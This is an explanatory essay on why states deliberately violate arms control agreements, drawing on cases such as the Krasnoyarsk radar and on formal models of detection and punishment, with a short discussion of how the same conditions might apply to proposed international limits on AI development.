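# Why states cheat on arms control agreements, and whether the same conditions hold for AI

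## What counts as cheating on an arms control agreement

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. Governments have signed dozens of them since the First World War, covering battleships, missiles, nuclear material, poison gas and biological weapons, and some governments secretly broke them. Their reasons are relevant again because some researchers now want states to agree on limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which a state could also break in secret.

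A Soviet radar is an example of such a breach. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles, and to place new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts that in 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing inland. Moscow said it would track objects in space. But in December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a defence official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, conceded in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty. Hoffman's *The Glasnost Tours* (2010) helped bring the memo to light. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze,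 did not admit an "open violation" to the Soviet parliament until October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

### Deliberate violation and its neighbours

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a deliberate violation, a breach that a state's leadership knows of and intends. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control historian Michael Krepon retells the decision from the account of two Soviet insiders. A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, meant brutal weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff pushed for the inland site because it was cheaper, and they could publicly claim that the radar was for space tracking. The Soviet leadership apparently did not intend to build the nationwide defence that the clause existed to prevent.

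Unlike this definition, international law does not generally require intent. Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and intent has to be proved only if the obligation itself mentions it. The U.S. State Department's annual review of other states' behaviour, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), likewise uses "violation" for any act or omission contrary to a binding obligation. An official finding of violation therefore does not establish that the state's leaders intended the breach, or even knew about it. When a firm, an agency or a group of researchers commits a breach that top leaders did not order, it is an unsanctioned violation, which has its own causes.

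It usually takes evidence from inside the government to establish what leaders knew, and that evidence tends to arrive late. Katayev's memo became public more than twenty years after he wrote it. Shevardnadze told parliament that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls this claim dubious, since two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a paper on how to bargain over the radar.

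Deliberate violation is easy to confuse with four other things, the first of which is honest disagreement over wording. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that negotiators cannot foresee every case, and that they sometimes cover up a dispute with wording that each side can interpret its own way. The ABM Treaty led to a well-known dispute of this kind. It banned the development and testing of space-based systems, but it defined an anti-missile system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In late 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading, under which the ban on testing did not cover newer technologies. *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper supporting that reading, objected that the "narrow" one kept American scientists from running realistic tests.

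Many defenders of the treaty thought the broad reading was a bad one. But the administration argued for it openly, whereas at least one Soviet official who worked on Krasnoyarsk did not believe his own side's legal case. That contrast is probably the best practical test of good faith, but it is imperfect. Chayes and Chayes concede that arguments over meaning often mix sincerity with evasion. Governments make some allowance for this uncertainty. The ABM Treaty set up a commission where the two sides could raise "situations which may be considered ambiguous", and the State Department has a separate category, the "compliance concern", for cases where the facts or the law are unclear.

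A state can also use a loophole, keeping to the words of the agreement while still getting something the other side would rather it did not have. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), also between Washington and Moscow, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Koch and her co-authors report that the first Trump administration pursued a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships partly in answer to Russian breaches of the INF Treaty, which let it respond in kind without breaking the treaty. Drafters can try to close such gaps with more detail, but Chayes and Chayes warn that precision creates loopholes of its own, because a long list of prohibitions can be read as allowing everything else.

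A state may also leave an agreement. Both the ABM and INF treaties let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and it had to state what those events were. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way in 2002. Withdrawal may wreck an agreement, and other parties may resent it more than a small breach, but it is not a violation. It also does not erase earlier violations. The State Department found that North Korea was already violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

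Some states fall short because they cannot do what they promised. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had declared the stockpile, and international inspectors verified the destruction, but building plants that could destroy the agents safely took far longer than the negotiators had allowed. Three non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia) had still not brought the required inspection agreement into force in 2024, but the State Department has not concluded that any of them has a secret programme. Neither these failures nor accidents meet the definition of cheating, because no leader intended them.

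Scholars dispute how much non-compliance these innocent explanations account for. Chayes and Chayes take the managerial view that most non-compliance comes from ambiguous treaty terms and states' limited capacity to comply, and that help and dialogue are the best response. Their critics take the enforcement view that demanding agreements last only if violators expect punishment.

### How states check one another

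Checking compliance usually starts with a declaration, in which a state reports what it holds and where. A state can lie, but Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a more detailed declaration requires a more detailed lie, which is easier to disprove. If a government reports the number of missiles at each base, one visit to one base can prove the declaration false, whereas disproving a single total requires knowing about a great many bases.

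National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. They don't require foreigners to enter the country being monitored, which helps explain why governments accepted them early. The ABM Treaty had each side rely on them, and barred each from interfering with the other's or deliberately hiding things from them. They work best on large objects in the open and on conspicuous events such as missile flights and nuclear explosions. Even so, the United States took some time to find the Krasnoyarsk station, which Shevardnadze compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids.

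In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility on a state's territory. Much of their work is counting, weighing and measuring with tape, but they use radiation detectors or X-ray scanners when they suspect a dummy. The host escorts them and checks their equipment for spying devices. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list, so detecting a missile hidden anywhere else depended on satellites and spies.

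Safeguards are the accounting and inspection system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state reports its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then verify the amounts, take samples and compare the building with its declared floor plan. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms to show whether anyone has touched the material since the last count. These checks do little to detect a plant that the state never declared, and Baker finds that the original system repeatedly missed such plants. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors much wider access. By the end of 2024 it was in force in 142 states.

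That wider access includes what the Chemical Weapons Convention calls a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to nearly any place in the country, declared or not. Its purpose is to turn a suspicion into evidence that other governments will believe. A satellite photograph may be ambiguous and a document from a rival's intelligence service may be forged, but unexplained particles of enriched uranium that an inspector wipes from a wall are harder to dismiss. Short notice gives the inspected state less time to remove such evidence.

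### The agreements

In the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the victors of the First World War imposed limits on Germany's military. The treaty capped the army at 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Allied officers carried out inspections in Germany until early 1927, after which there were none.

The interwar naval treaties limited the fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan, and to a lesser degree those of France and Italy. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and limited any one ship to 35,000 tons. A London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaties did not provide for inspectors, so each government had to decide whether to believe the displacements the others reported for their new ships.

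Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), five states could keep the nuclear weapons they already had, and every other member promised never to acquire any. The IAEA uses safeguards to check that members keep this promise.

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but lets them work with the same organisms for medicine and defence. It has no inspectorate, and members only exchange information about their laboratories. Koch and her co-authors use it as their example of an agreement that parties will inevitably violate but that may still be worth having for the norm it sets. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans use as well as development, production and stockpiling. It requires members to destroy their stocks, and an international body in The Hague inspects both military sites and commercial chemical plants.

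The ABM Treaty let each side defend two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. Each side could check the other's compliance only by national technical means. The INF Treaty had the most intrusive verification Washington and Moscow had yet accepted. Each side handed over a list of every missile, launcher and base, watched the other destroy its missiles, and could then make 185 further inspections over thirteen years. American inspectors also permanently watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspection rights expired in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the United States first declared Russia in violation in 2014, over a ground-launched cruise missile.

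### Five conditions, and the case of AI

Five conditions recur in explanations of deliberate violation: the forbidden weapon has high military value, civilian work can serve as cover for it, the political system is closed, detection is unlikely, and the government expects a light penalty if caught. The last condition goes back at least to Ikle's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), which argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator who does not also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

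All five conditions are hypotheses, and they are not independent, since good civilian cover also lowers the odds of detection. Much of the evidence for them comes from studying states that cheated. Koch and her co-authors asked twelve questions, several of them close to these conditions, about four cases, all of them cases of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the sample might be called skewed, and reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. Even if that is true, many states comply with agreements that others violate. Nearly all the members that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have never built any, and some of them surely had closed governments or large civilian nuclear industries. A condition predicts cheating only if it is more common among states that cheated than among those that did not.

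AI has no record of either kind. No treaty now limits how capable an AI system a state may build, or how much computing power it may use to do so. The closest the two leading AI powers have come is a political statement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, in which Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement does not limit AI development, and treaty limits exist only as proposals. Baker, for instance, imagines a rule that developers must stop training a large model once its ability to mount cyberattacks reaches an agreed level, with inspectors checking the specialised chips used for training. Any claim about who would cheat on such a rule has to rest on its proposed terms, on what outsiders can observe of chips and data centres, and on how comparable AI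 is to weapons.

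## The choice to cheat as a weighing of gain, risk and penalty

A government that considers breaking an agreement in secret has to guess how much it would gain from the forbidden weapons, how likely other states are to find out, and what they would do about it. Around 1960, when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, most of the debate was about detecting violations. Fred Ikle, who later headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate neglected how states would respond after detecting one.

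### After detection

Ikle argued in his 1960 memorandum, and again in a 1961 magazine article, that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that expects to talk the other parties out of reacting, get around their reaction or put up with it. He therefore considered how much a violator would fear each of four kinds of response. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article at length and compares it with the events of the following forty years.

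He expected little from world opinion, mainly because the public forgets quickly. Public anger also depends on evidence that people accept as authoritative and impartial.

The injured country can react politically, for instance with sanctions. Ikle thought these would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because the injured government may have long-term policies that matter more than a breach it can no longer undo. He doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

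The injured country can also take military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without an agreement. If one side secretly tests nuclear weapons, for example, the other can resume testing. Ikle pointed out that this is a weak deterrent, because the violator gains an advantage if the cheating goes unnoticed and only ends up where it would have been without the agreement if it is caught. He described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Roberts adds that an injured state cannot always restore the balance in kind. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and he saw no prospect of it rebuilding that arsenal in response to Russia's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

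Ikle had more faith in measures that go beyond restoring the balance. He argued that a violation reveals the rival to be aggressive, so the injured state should abandon negotiated restraint and arm itself more heavily than before. The violator then has to fear that cheating will leave it worse off in the long run. But the injured state also takes on a heavier defence burden and a riskier arms race, which Ikle called a "double sacrifice", and he was pessimistic about such a programme's chances.

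He does not settle how much detection is enough, or whether losing the agreement is ever a sufficient penalty. Formal models from the late 1980s addressed parts of these questions. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) assessed inspections by their effect on both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader, which might fall if a hidden programme has to be smaller or slower. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) asked what keeps an agreement going when no third party can enforce it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) object that earlier work of this kind treated imperfect detection as a given, although a state can choose how much to let its rival see.

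### The Coe–Vaynman model

The model has two states, A and B. B might arm, and A wants to prevent that. They are bargaining over a set of disputed issues, and the whole of what they dispute is worth 1 in each period. Periods are short and follow one another indefinitely. Each one goes like this:

1. A either offers B a division of the disputed issues or takes a costly action against B. The costly action stands for anything that protects A's relative power at a price, such as invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup, or building up its own arms. It ends the game.
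2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may succeed or fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it immediately, because B wants to use its new strength in the bargaining. If it fails, A may or may not receive a signal at the start of the next period that B tried.

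Both states know everything about the situation, except that A cannot directly see whether B decides to arm. A's signal can miss arming, but it never gives a false alarm.

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and in return A makes B better offers than it otherwise would. If A detects cheating, the deal ends and both states act as they would have without it. A withdraws the better offers and either tolerates B's arming or responds by arming itself or going to war.

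Coe and Vaynman first consider a deal without inspections, where A relies on its own satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Patience: what a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now (between 0 and 1) |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret arming succeeds |
| τ | Detection probability: the chance that A discovers a period of arming that has not yet succeeded |
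| S | The value the deal creates: what both states together have under the deal, minus what they would have without it |
| k | What one period of arming costs B |
| W | B's payoff once it has armed |
| V | B's payoff when A catches and punishes it |

W, V and S are totals over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k now for a chance λ of having the weapon next period, and having it is worth W − V more than being punished. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. The most A can offer for compliance is S, because A would rather have no deal than give up more. B loses this reward if it gets the weapon, since A then knows, or if it fails and A detects the attempt, so the chance of losing it is λ + τ(1−λ).

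The condition comes from comparing two courses of action. If B complies, it goes into the next period with at most V + S. If B arms, it pays k and goes into the next period with one of three payoffs: W if the arming succeeds, V if it fails and A notices, and V + S if it fails and A does not notice. So B complies if

δ(V + S) ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1−λ)τV + (1−λ)(1−τ)(V + S)]

Moving the terms with S to the left gives the shorter condition above.

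The punishment in this model is a return to the world without an agreement, which is roughly Ikle's restoring response. It can still deter B, because B would lose the benefits of the agreement. If S is zero, the left-hand side is also zero, and B cheats whenever the expected gain from arming exceeds its cost. Ikle described this situation with his coin toss. So his doubts about merely restoring the balance hold for agreements that give the violator little, but not for those that give it a lot.

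Ikle's harsher penalties are harder to fit into the model in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where A can threaten only what it would want to do when the time came. If A would tolerate B's arming without a deal, it can't credibly threaten anything worse after B breaks one. Ikle's double sacrifice requires a government to commit itself to losses it may later prefer to avoid, and B can anticipate this.

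### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.10, k = 0.02, S = 2 and W − V = 8. With this δ, everything the two states dispute, now and in the future, is worth 20 in total (1 divided by 0.05). The deal saves a tenth of that total, while successful cheating would win B two-fifths of it.

The temptation is 0.95 × 0.10 × 8 − 0.02 = 0.74. The expected loss is 0.95 × 2 × (0.10 + 0.90τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The loss is at least as large as the temptation when τ is at least 0.55 ÷ 1.71, or about 0.32, which means A has to discover roughly one in three periods of secret arming.

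One thing changes at a time in the table, and B's punishment payoff, V, changes only in the last row. The right-hand column gives the chance that B would succeed if it kept arming until it had the weapon or A caught it, with detection exactly at the required level.

| Case | Detection needed per period | Chance that B arms before A catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.32 | 26% |
| Arming succeeds faster (λ = 0.20) | 0.74 | 25% |
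| Arming gains more (W − V = 12) | 0.54 | 17% |
| The deal creates less value (S = 1) | 0.75 | 13% |
| Harsher punishment (V falls by 1, so S = 3 and W − V = 9) | 0.21 | 34% |

A detection probability of 0.32 in each period is enough to sustain the deal because B would need ten periods on average to succeed, and A has a new chance to catch it in each. When arming costs little, B is in effect choosing between keeping S for certain and gambling on winning W − V. The deal holds if B's chance of winning the gamble is no greater than about S divided by W − V. This limit is 2/8 with the starting values and 1/8 when S is 1, close to the figures in the right-hand column. B's chance of winning is almost the same in the second row as in the first, but A needs a much higher detection probability to keep it there because B is arming faster.

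The fourth row covers more than one situation. S would fall to 1 if A had less to fear without the deal and so would give up less to keep it. The effect on B is the same if the deal creates 2 but A passes only half of it to B. Agreements imposed on a defeated state may be an extreme case of this, and Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to violate agreements that others forced them to accept.

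In most arms races, both sides can arm. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and find that the deal has to reward both states out of the same S. Two identical states with the starting values in the table can each receive only half of S, so each must be able to detect the other's arming with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.32.

### Where the five conditions enter

High military value corresponds to W − V. This depends on how far cheating would shift the balance of power, and so on the terms of the agreement as well as the weapon. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically proficient state that agrees to limit its nuclear weapons. A limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because secretly going from none to a few shifts the balance much more than adding a few to a hundred. But if the weapon is very dangerous, the arms race or war that the deal prevents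 may also be more costly, which raises S and makes the deal easier to keep. High military value alone therefore doesn't show that a state will cheat.

Civilian cover lowers τ because outsiders find it harder to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons with a similar impact, since a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything in civilian use. A civilian industry can also raise λ if it already has the skills and equipment that the weapon requires. In the table, doubling λ more than doubles the detection needed, which suggests that this second effect is large.

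The model has no separate variable for a closed political system. Such a system affects the result mainly through τ, because foreigners learn less about a country without a free press. In the model, a democracy and a dictatorship with the same values for every variable would make the same choice. Koch and her co-authors think that authoritarian governments also cheat because they have little respect for law, but the model provides no evidence for or against that claim.

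Weak odds of detection mean a low τ, and light penalties mean a high V. The effect of each depends on the other. If A makes the punishment harsher, lowering V, the reward B can lose grows by the same amount, but so does the difference between being armed and being punished. These effects mostly cancel out when τ is small. The net effect is δτ(1−λ) times the reduction in V, which is zero if A never detects anything. Harsher penalties therefore help in proportion to detection, and detection helps in proportion to S, what B would lose if the deal ended.

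Counting how many of the five conditions a state meets may not reliably predict whether it will cheat. A state could meet four of them and still comply because it values the agreement highly.

### Perfect monitoring and the size of the temptation

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat, as long as monitoring can be made perfect and is harmless. Monitoring is harmless if it reveals whether B is arming and nothing else that would help A in a war or an arms race.

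Suppose B could quickly build a decisive weapon, and A could respond only slowly and badly. A deal can still benefit both, even if B might break it, provided A can monitor it closely enough. Without a deal, B will arm, and A will see it and respond slowly. The same thing happens if B breaks a perfectly monitored deal, so A is no worse off for having signed, and B gains no military advantage by signing and then cheating. As long as the deal lasts, both save what they would have spent on arming or fighting, and they can divide this saving so that both prefer the deal. Because both strictly gain from it, the monitoring can be slightly less than perfect.

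If states can always remove the fear of cheating by opening up to monitoring, that fear cannot by itself explain why they make so few arms control agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements are rare because monitoring often harms the state that admits it. Access good enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit, as Saddam Hussein feared in Iraq.

The result also depends on periods being short. In the worked example, if λ is 0.20 and W − V is 12, the detection probability needed is 1.24, so even perfect monitoring would fail. This happens because a deal gives B a head start of one period. Without a deal, A could attack or build up before B began arming, but under a deal A waits and learns of the arming only at the start of the next period. If B has a one-in-five chance of finishing in that time, the head start may be worth more to it than the deal.

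Coe and Vaynman avoid the problem by assuming that very little arming can happen in a single period, and their proof relies on λ and k being as small as necessary. Halving the period in the example, and adjusting the other numbers to match, lowers the threshold to about 0.58. So the result holds if A learns of the arming long before B is likely to finish. That is plausible for a battleship that takes years to build, but much less plausible for a capability that a state could acquire between inspections.

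### What the model leaves out

The model treats B as a single decision-maker that consistently pursues its own interests. Ikle treated governments the same way, but Roberts observes that by 2001 this picture had given way to one of competing influences within each government. Because B can only violate an agreement by choosing to, the model excludes unauthorized violations.

The Krasnoyarsk radar also fits the model badly, although Soviet leaders knew about it. Coe and Vaynman assume that cheating costs money, so k is positive, but the Krasnoyarsk site was cheaper than a lawful one. When k is negative, a state can be tempted to cheat even without any military advantage.

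The model also has no false alarms, so A never punishes a state that complied. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. If each period had a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm always ended the deal, a state that complied perfectly would have a 64 percent chance of losing the deal within twenty periods. Compliance would then be worth less to that state, making cheating relatively more attractive.

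Governments can try to avoid this by punishing only when the evidence is strong, but that makes it easier for real violators to escape punishment. They may also disagree about the evidence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to persuade many friendly governments, which then became more sceptical of American evidence in general.

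Probably the most important simplification is that both states know all the numbers. A knows how tempted B is to cheat, and B knows exactly how A would respond. A would therefore never offer a deal that it expected B to break, and B would never be surprised by a punishment. Nobody cheats in the deals that Coe and Vaynman analyse. If the condition fails, the two states make no agreement. Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence likewise concerns which agreements states managed to make, and provides little information about which ones they later broke.

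Real violations must therefore come from something outside the model. Circumstances may change after the signing, for instance when a new leader wants the weapon more or a new technology makes it quicker to build. The agreement may also have been imposed, or one side may have misjudged the other. Koch and colleagues conclude that Moscow built the Krasnoyarsk radar despite the likelihood of detection because it expected a response it could accept. Instead, Washington demanded for more than six years that the Soviets dismantle the radar, until they agreed. In the model's terms, Soviet leaders had overestimated V.

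## How often states cheat, and why the record is disputed

The Krasnoyarsk radar shows how a government can misjudge the penalty for cheating, but it is only one case. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about how often governments cheat and what would count as evidence.

### The managerial view

The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes, whose managerial view is close to Henkin's, admit that people repeat this claim without offering evidence, and they doubt that anyone could collect it. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh the peaceful borders against the invasions.

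They therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and they give three reasons. Officials have little time to reassess whether every commitment is still worthwhile, so following the existing rule is usually easiest. A treaty also reflects interests that each government worked out during long negotiations at home and abroad. Finally, officials feel bound by law, and would hardly take such care over the wording of treaties if they expected it to constrain nobody.

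Their claim that few breaches are deliberate rests mostly on general knowledge of foreign affairs. The one figure they cite comes from the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign policy and identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which the country seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. That count covers one country and only the cases Keohane found interesting, so it isn't a rate of violation.

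Chayes and Chayes also question whether perfect compliance is the right standard. American police mostly ignore drivers who exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour, and governments similarly tolerate small treaty breaches while the main bargain holds. The Reagan administration sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations but never seriously pursued withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes favour consultation, technical help and more openness over sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

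### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply but dispute the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, but those in her district may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to keep breaking.

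To interpret a compliance record, an observer needs to know how much the treaty demands. Downs and colleagues measure this by what they call depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The measure is crude because nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating that from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend.

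They consider some of the best-known Soviet-American agreements shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, required some cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

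The INF Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required deeper cuts than earlier arms control treaties. START cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither treaty set penalties for violators. Downs and colleagues are unsure how much the two treaties demanded. The cuts were large compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, but the political system behind that behaviour was collapsing, so the treaties may have demanded less than they appear to.

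*Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) checks more systematically whether shallow agreements are the norm. Lippert and a co-author examined 29 European agreements on non-nuclear forces between rival states, from 1918 onwards, and found that seven changed the military status quo by reducing the stronger side's advantage. They hypothesized that a stronger state gives up some of its advantage only if it is short of resources, and that even then it may not. Predictions based on this hypothesis were right in 23 of the 29 cases.

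Most of these agreements asked little of the stronger party, as Downs and colleagues would expect. That doesn't establish that states break deep agreements more often. In a later chapter, Lippert studies success and failure using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. The conditions are how much authority the parties delegated to an outside body, whether they limited national forces, whether they demilitarised an area, and whether great powers were rivals. But an agreement can fail without anyone cheating, for example when a party lawfully withdraws, so the share of agreements that failed is not a rate of cheating.

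### Why deeper agreements need more enforcement

Downs and colleagues make their theoretical case with two trading states, each of which would like to keep its own tariffs high while the other lowers its tariffs. Without a treaty, both charge 100 percent. With one, both cut their tariffs by the same amount. If one cheats, the other suspends cooperation for a set number of periods. The treaty can hold if

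G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here G is what a state gains from one period of cheating, L is what it loses in each period of suspension, n is the number of periods, and δ is patience, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. The cheat has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained, whether or not this matches the harm to the victim.

Downs and colleagues set δ, the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one, at 0.95. G is the one-period gain from cheating, and L is the loss from each period of suspended cooperation. Two periods of suspension are enough to deter cheating if G is no more than about 1.85 times L, and permanent suspension is enough if G is no more than 19 times L. Both G and L grow as a treaty gets deeper, but G grows faster. Sustaining a tariff cut of 5 percent takes two periods of suspension, and even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut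 of more than 37.19 percent.

Those percentages depend on assumptions about trade and do not apply to weapons, but the general pattern still holds as long as the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's example of warhead limits follows a similar pattern.

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that, according to Downs and colleagues, the expectation of punishment helped sustain some Soviet-American agreements that had no formal enforcement clauses.

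Their main historical example is the Washington naval treaty, which they describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, and neither vague wording nor lack of capacity explains that. Some of their other naval examples are weaker. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the U.S. Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Japan built the battleship *Yamato* far heavier than it announced, but only after it had left the treaty.

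They also reinterpret a case that the managerial school regards as a model of its approach. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships discharged three to more than thirty times the legal amount. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, but ports could also detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost operators about $20,000 a day. The case is evidence for combining better monitoring with stronger penalties, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

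### The managerial rejoinder

Chayes and Chayes wrote three years before this critique, but their article already contains parts of an answer. They agree that governments write treaties they expect to be able to keep, and they think a loose first agreement can lead to a stricter one. For example, in the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, governments promised little more than to cooperate on research and policy. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase out those chemicals. Downs and colleagues reply that most of the emissions cuts came before governments ratified the protocol, so it may have required little that was not already happening.

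Downs and colleagues also expected managerial scholars to reply that security differs from trade and the environment because mutual suspicion has long dominated it. This reply would help the managerial view in general but weaken it for arms control. If states are most tempted to exploit each other over weapons, enforcement should matter most there.

The two sides are closer on weapons than their labels suggest. Chayes and Chayes argue that a Soviet anti-missile system that violated the ABM Treaty would have provoked a hostile American reaction "across the board", while the same system without a treaty would have brought a limited response. They take this as evidence that treaties create real obligations, but a Soviet planner could just as well have seen the reaction as a penalty.

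They still disagree about whether governments need to prepare penalties in advance. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high probability of discovery deters a would-be violator "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because it reduces the expected benefits of cheating. But discovery reduces those benefits only if someone acts on it, as Ikle argued in 1961.

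### Counting nuclear violations

Using a dataset by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a weapon while it was a member, although North Korea acquired one a few years after announcing its withdrawal. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under safeguards, and the most advanced programmes relied on secret sites.

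Baker looks at three treaties between Washington and Moscow that had extensive inspections: the INF Treaty, START and its 2010 successor, New START. The only allegation of serious secret non-compliance under these treaties was the American charge over Russia's cruise missile, made 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect. Baker finds no clear and prominent breach of a nuclear test ban. The main doubtful case is the Vela incident of 1979, when a member of the treaty against atmospheric tests may have secretly exploded a nuclear device.

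These counts leave out undiscovered programmes, though Baker gives two reasons to think there are few. A state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has them, and a change of leadership or incentives can lead a state to reveal a programme it once hid. But Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, were slow to announce them. The argument from deterrence also applies mainly to programmes that succeeded, and a government that quietly abandons a small one may never have a reason to mention it.

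International inspectors cannot provide a complete record of compliance. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest safeguards had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The lack of an accusation against those states did not mean that inspectors had found them compliant.

### Who joins

The record also depends on which states sign. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and all built nuclear weapons, so their programmes do not appear in any count of violations.

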